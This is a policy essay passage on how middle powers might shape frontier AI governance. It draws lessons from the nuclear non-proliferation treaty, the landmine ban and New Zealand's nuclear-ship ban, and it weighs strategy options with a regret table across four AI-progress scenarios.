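In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the UN that states without nuclear weapons should promise not to acquire them, and that states with them should promise not to spread them. Ireland had nothing to withhold from the United States or the Soviet Union. Its proposal gained support, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement along these lines. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

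The leading powers caused much of the delay. The United States was considering a nuclear fleet shared with NATO allies, including West Germany, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept a treaty that allowed it. China's first nuclear test in 1964 increased American worries about how many countries might follow. The United States gave up the fleet, and in 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

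Aiken had supplied an idea and a text by the time the superpowers wanted them. Non-nuclear states also won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. That promise has no deadline or penalty, and all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have nuclear weapons.

A similar AI treaty would be easiest to agree if it stopped other countries from building dangerous systems but didn't restrict the two leaders. Limits on the leaders would be more like the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. Still, the nuclear case suggests that the middle powers now drafting standards and testing verification are right to do so, because a shock could change the leaders' interests, as China's nuclear test did.

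### The bans on landmines and nuclear weapons

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. He went outside the usual UN disarmament talks, where any major power could block a decision. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, and the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed without the United States, Russia or China.

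Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. The United States never joined but barely used these mines for decades. The treaty wasn't the only cause. Senator Patrick Leahy had already persuaded Congress to stop exports in 1992, and many American soldiers considered the mines dispensable. In 1996 a group of retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly told the president that the army could do without them.

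Restraint over anti-personnel mines has weakened as the weapons have become more useful. Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine, the United States agreed to send some to Kyiv in 2024, and five members of the Mine Ban Treaty that border Russia decided to leave it in 2025.

In July 2017, 122 states, the same number that had signed the Ottawa landmine treaty twenty years earlier, voted for a treaty that forbids its members to possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France stayed away from the talks and said they did not intend ever to join. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, but the nuclear powers have continued to modernise theirs.

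The two campaigns had similar numbers and used similar methods, so their different results probably came from how much the weapons mattered to their owners. Frontier AI is much closer to nuclear weapons in this respect. A landmine-style campaign might still work against a practice that developers could give up with little loss, such as testing internet-connected agents that can attack computers.

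### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, refused to admit ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. In February 1985 it turned away a destroyer, the USS Buchanan, because American policy was never to say whether a ship carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand could withhold only the use of its ports, which the US navy could easily do without.

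American officials were more worried that Japan or Australia might copy New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships. The United States cancelled joint exercises, reduced intelligence sharing and, in 1986, suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. It did not impose trade sanctions. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987 and has kept it since. Relations slowly improved, and an American warship visited again in 2016, but the United States had not changed its nuclear policy to suit New Zealand.

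New Zealand's government thought its nuclear ban lowered the country's exposure to nuclear risk, but the ban did not affect how many weapons anyone built. A country could similarly keep a foreign AI system out of its hospitals and ministries, but it would have more trouble keeping out an AI agent that had escaped onto the internet. Losing an ally's protection over such a ban would also be more dangerous for South Korea or Estonia than for New Zealand, which is far from any likely invader.

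### Why some pressure worked

The entries below are rough judgements, and six well-known cases can't prove a general rule.

| Case | Price of yielding for the stronger side | Shared interests | Unity of the weaker side | Allies inside the stronger state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia | Moderate | Both needed the chips | Dutch acted mostly alone | Few | Stalemate |
| EU digital rules | Moderate | Few | Firm on old laws, split on a new tax | Courts, researchers | Laws kept, perhaps softer enforcement |
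| Non-proliferation treaty | Low | Strong | Strong | Many officials | Treaty with both superpowers |
| Landmine ban | Fairly low | Partial | Strong | A senator, retired generals | No US signature, less use |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Very high | Few | Strong among supporters, no NATO members | Weak | No change |
| New Zealand | Low, apart from the example | Few | Alone | Few | Ban kept, US protection lost |

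Unity has helped smaller states resist a stronger state's demands more than it has helped them change that state's policy. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies. President Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, finds that such attempts to impose American rules on allies repeatedly caused crises. It describes the agreement between Washington and its allies over controls on China as "narrow and fragile". A united Europe may therefore be able to keep its AI rules even if it can't make the United States adopt them.

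A demand is harder to dismiss when it comes from a domestic ally, such as an American general who says the army doesn't need landmines, than when it comes from a Canadian minister. Foreign governments could give American safety advocates test results and incident reports to use in Washington. Leicht's warning applies here, because an open alliance with foreign regulators could also help the advocates' opponents.

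Frontier AI differs from earlier cases mainly in how much the powerful state could gain. If American leaders saw a 10% chance that a project would give them a decisive strategic advantage, and valued that advantage at $20 trillion, their expected gain would be $2 trillion. A coalition whose sanctions cost the United States $200 billion a year would have to maintain them for ten years to offset that gain. Far weaker pressure could secure a requirement to report incidents, which might cost developers $100 million a year.

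The calculation changes if the same leaders also fear the project, because a 10% chance of a catastrophe costing more than $20 trillion would cancel the expected gain even without sanctions. Good evidence of danger could therefore influence them more than a trade penalty, if they believed it. An agreement would then resemble the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with smaller states drafting the text and providing the inspectors.

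### The first fine on an American AI developer

The most informative event would be the Commission's first large fine on an American company under the AI Act's safety rules. By early December 2026, the Commission had only requested information.

The reason for the fine would matter as much as the amount. A fine for poor containment, with an order to correct it, would test whether the EU can change how a developer works. A fine for a missing summary of training data would show little about this, since the company could easily publish one.

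If the company changed its test environments everywhere and Washington only complained, Leicht's prediction would look too pessimistic. It would look right if Trump imposed new tariffs and the Commission then withdrew the order. The company might also pay the fine and change nothing outside Europe. The EU would then have won the legal dispute without making the world much safer.

A lack of fines would be harder to interpret, because developers might be obeying the rules or the Commission might be avoiding another dispute with Washington. The Google case could provide earlier evidence, because Trump has publicly demanded that the EU cancel that fine. If the EU gave in over an app store, it would be unlikely to resist similar pressure over a frontier model.

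## How the best strategy depends on the speed of AI progress and the leaders' margin

A middle power's plans depend partly on how much a lead in AI will be worth, which is uncertain. A $500 billion frontier model might be worth the money if nothing else came close, but not if a free download did nearly as well. Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment therefore base the choice of strategy on the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", their name for the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. How hard Washington would fight a foreign AI rule also depends partly on what it expects its lead to be worth.

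Their four scenarios combine the speed of progress with the size of the premium. Fast progress and a large premium lead to "Chokepoint World". Judging by their names, the other three are "Tiered Access" with slow progress and a large premium, "Transform or Die" with fast progress and a small premium, and "Adopt for Advantage" with slow progress and a small premium. The two variables aren't fully independent, since heavy spending on computing power may both speed up progress and widen the lead. The world could also move from one scenario to another.

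### The four scenarios

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. More computing power brings large gains, and export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips. Developers also learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States imposes more aggressive restrictions than those of June 2026, and its government and developers gain most. Winter-Levy and his colleagues suggest that some middle powers should invest in a chokepoint or find another form of mutual dependence.

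Countries without such a position might never recover. The research organisation RAND models competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In this model, the blocs converge under some conditions, but under others each advance helps produce the next, until a follower can no longer catch up through policy or competition alone.

Tiered Access could arise if progress slowed but the best models stayed expensive to build and hard to copy. Washington would have time to sort countries into classes, so trusted allies would gain and China's partners would lose. The strictness of the classes would depend on how AI was most useful. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power can keep its systems to itself and still benefit if AI mainly strengthens armed forces, but that if AI mainly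 strengthens the economy, a lead brings little benefit until companies at home, and ideally in allied countries, use it. A middle power would do best to negotiate guaranteed access while it had time, and keep a fallback.

Transform or Die would follow if rivals kept matching each rapid advance within months. Every country and every criminal could then get powerful AI cheaply. Companies that reorganised around AI would undercut those that didn't, so the countries that changed fastest would gain. AI developers might not gain, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that capable open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading companies' profit margins. The best strategy would combine rapid adoption with heavy spending on defence. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a similar set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations,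 treats open-weight models as a protection against concentrated power that is safe only with strong defences against misuse.

In Adopt for Advantage, general progress levels off and developers turn to tools for particular jobs. Good models are cheap everywhere, so countries gain by using them well, and those that paid for an exclusive lead lose. RUSI, a London defence institute, already recommends this approach. Its *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that a model close to the best is good enough for most uses, from manufacturing to healthcare.

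Many governments seem to expect a small premium. Leicht explains in *The Delhi Gap* that they distrust American predictions of superintelligence because the companies making these predictions charge more for their best models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the claim that all economic value will depend on frontier models. She thinks accepting it would lead Europe to subsidise American data centres in return for access. The companies' commercial motive is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false.

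### How fast AI is advancing

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models that don't reason this way have improved by only 6 points a year.

The rise since 2024 has been rapid but roughly linear, without the acceleration that *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts once AI does most AI research. An index can miss changes in usefulness, though, because a few extra points may turn a model that needs constant supervision into one that can finish a job.

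Forecasts differ even more. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. Many leaders of frontier companies expect this pattern to continue, while other researchers are more sceptical. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the companies hold most of the knowledge about new models.

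### How large the premium is

The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro can look close behind the leaders, far behind them or ahead, depending on the measure. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put it 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

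These results can all be correct. A lag in days measures how long ago the leaders had the follower's current score, so it barely changes on the day a leader jumps ahead by ten points. A general index averages many skills, while a bank may need only one of them.

Estimates of the lag over longer periods also vary. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. For open-weight models from any country, it puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 index points. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates their lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

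Extrapolating from one measure can be badly misleading. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in a single index in June and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Cloutier and colleagues warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once all the leading models pass an old test, it can no longer show a gap between them.

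Analysts disagree about whether the American lead over China is shrinking or growing. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the lead as narrow and probably shrinking, while Tom's Hardware expects China's lag to grow to as much as nine months.

The same lag also matters more when progress is fast:

*premium in index points = points gained per year × lag in years*

When AI progresses at 14 points a year, a seven-month lag leaves followers about 8 points behind. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same lag would leave them about 16 points behind. They would have to halve their lag to keep the premium constant, so rapid progress could lead to Chokepoint World even if followers copied as quickly as before.

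### Whether restricted models widen the gap

Restricting access to AI models gives permitted users a head start. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a handful of American companies had been using Anthropic's Mythos model for two months by late May 2026. A later executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the measured American lead because developers use their models privately before release.

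A restriction can also slow the followers, who learn from the leaders' published models. The article cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should put them 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that the Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, so the lag could double if followers lost this and other ways to learn from the leaders.

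American companies are trying to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter rules on renting chips have allegedly delayed models from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

American policy will probably keep pushing in this direction. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

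The premium already differs between users. A bank choosing a model for financial research may find an open one as good as any, while a cyber agency that can't get the restricted models is already close to Tiered Access. A government therefore shouldn't use one estimate of the premium for its whole economy.

### Choosing without knowing the scenario

The scores below are invented. They rate from 0 to 10 how well each option would protect a middle power's standing and access to AI, after costs, and assume a country that already has some industry the frontier needs. "Regret" is how much worse an option does than the best choice in hindsight:

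*regret = best score in the scenario − score of the chosen option*

| Option | Chokepoint World | Tiered Access | Transform or Die | Adopt for Advantage | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own frontier model | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Alliance | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Hedging | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Chokepoint investment | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Resilience | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Building its own frontier model scores a country only 1 in Adopt for Advantage, because it could download one nearly as good. Hedging does best there but poorly in Chokepoint World, where the fallback is far behind. Chokepoint investment has the smallest worst-case regret, at 3 points. This result agrees with Winter-Levy and his colleagues.

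The result depends heavily on chokepoint investment's score of 9 in Chokepoint World. Suppose the leverage failed under American pressure, as the Dutch government's did, and the score were 2. The country's best choice in that scenario would then be its own frontier model, which scores 6. Hedging would win overall, because its largest regret would be 3, compared with 4 for chokepoint investment. Hedging would score the same as before, but its regret in that scenario would be smaller because the best alternative would be worse. The two options tie if the score in question is between 3 and 6, and chokepoint investment wins if it is higher.

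A country without a suitable industry should use a low score there, because it would first have to create a chokepoint. Leicht recommends looking for one in any sector, not just chips, that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects. If AI designed new drugs faster than anyone could test them, for example, a country that ran clinical trials well would have something to bargain with.

Regret also doesn't account for how likely each scenario is. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that sorts possible futures for American policymakers, recommends thinking in probabilities. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, hedging has a higher average score than chokepoint investment, using the original scores, once the chance of a small premium exceeds about 58%. A government that accepts RUSI's view should therefore hedge and adopt, but one that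 expects American restrictions to tighten has more reason to invest in a chokepoint.

Governments can combine options, but not all of them work at a smaller scale. A resilience programme cut by half still protects half the hospitals, but spending only half the money needed for a chokepoint may buy nothing.

### How the ranking changes for global risk

The Carnegie framework ranks strategies by a country's standing and access to AI, so it leaves out whether they make the world safer. The next table adds invented safety scores, from −5 (much more dangerous) to +5 (much safer).

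| Option | Largest national regret | Effect on global risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint investment | 3 | 0 if the country bargains for access, +2 if it wins safety conditions |
| Alliance | 4 | 0 |
| Hedging | 6 | −1 |
| Resilience | 6 | +3 |
| Own frontier model | 7 | −2 |

Resilience ranks first for the world but ties for third for the country, because other countries also benefit from fixed software and better detection of new diseases. Its score of +3 is mainly for reducing the risk from misuse, and would fall towards zero in a Chokepoint World where the main danger was losing control of a superintelligence. Building a domestic frontier model ranks last for both, though it could make the world safer if it persuaded the leaders to slow down. Alliance scores 0 because a larger American lead could result in more caution or just more speed.

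PYMNTS reports that LaForge and Orr want middle powers to use their leverage for safety and to agree on red lines at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Paying for inspectors for a future agreement could affect global risk more than any option in the table, but it would do little to improve a country's access to AI.

A small margin between the leaders and other countries is good for those countries' access to advanced AI, but it can be bad for global safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that China will match Mythos within months, possibly with a model that anyone could download. A large margin gives defenders more time but concentrates power in one country.

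It might also give the United States room to slow down. ChinaTalk argues that American developers could accept some limits on computing power without losing their lead, partly because Chinese companies would have fewer advances to copy. If so, Washington could regulate without first reaching an agreement with Beijing, and allies could press it to do so. Qian's interviews suggest a political obstacle, because officials who can't say how much of a lead is enough may never feel safe giving any of it up.

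### Signs of each scenario

A government can track the speed of AI progress with a public index and use its own work to measure how much better the best model it can buy is than the best it can download. Every few months, it could give both models the same real tasks and count how many only the purchased model completes. Private tasks are more reliable than public tests, which developers can train on.

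Chokepoint World would become more likely if the index rose well above 14 points a year while the open-weight lag passed nine months. Other signs would be American developers keeping their best models internal for longer, and the US government restricting foreign access without interrupting service at home.

Slower progress with a persistent lag would point to Tiered Access, especially if Washington published lists of trusted countries or made access part of trade deals. A government that expected this should get its guarantees before the lists were final.

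In Transform or Die, growth in the index would accelerate, but open models would keep up. Prices would fall quickly, distillation would continue despite the new defences, and criminals would use new abilities within weeks. In Adopt for Advantage, prices would also fall quickly, but progress would be slower. Growth in the index might slow towards 6 points a year, and most offices would stop noticing new models.

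Unreleased models are the hardest to track, so public indexes would show an acceleration late if developers kept the systems behind it private. A testing institute with access before release might notice months earlier, which is another reason for a middle power to build one or share its staff with Britain's.
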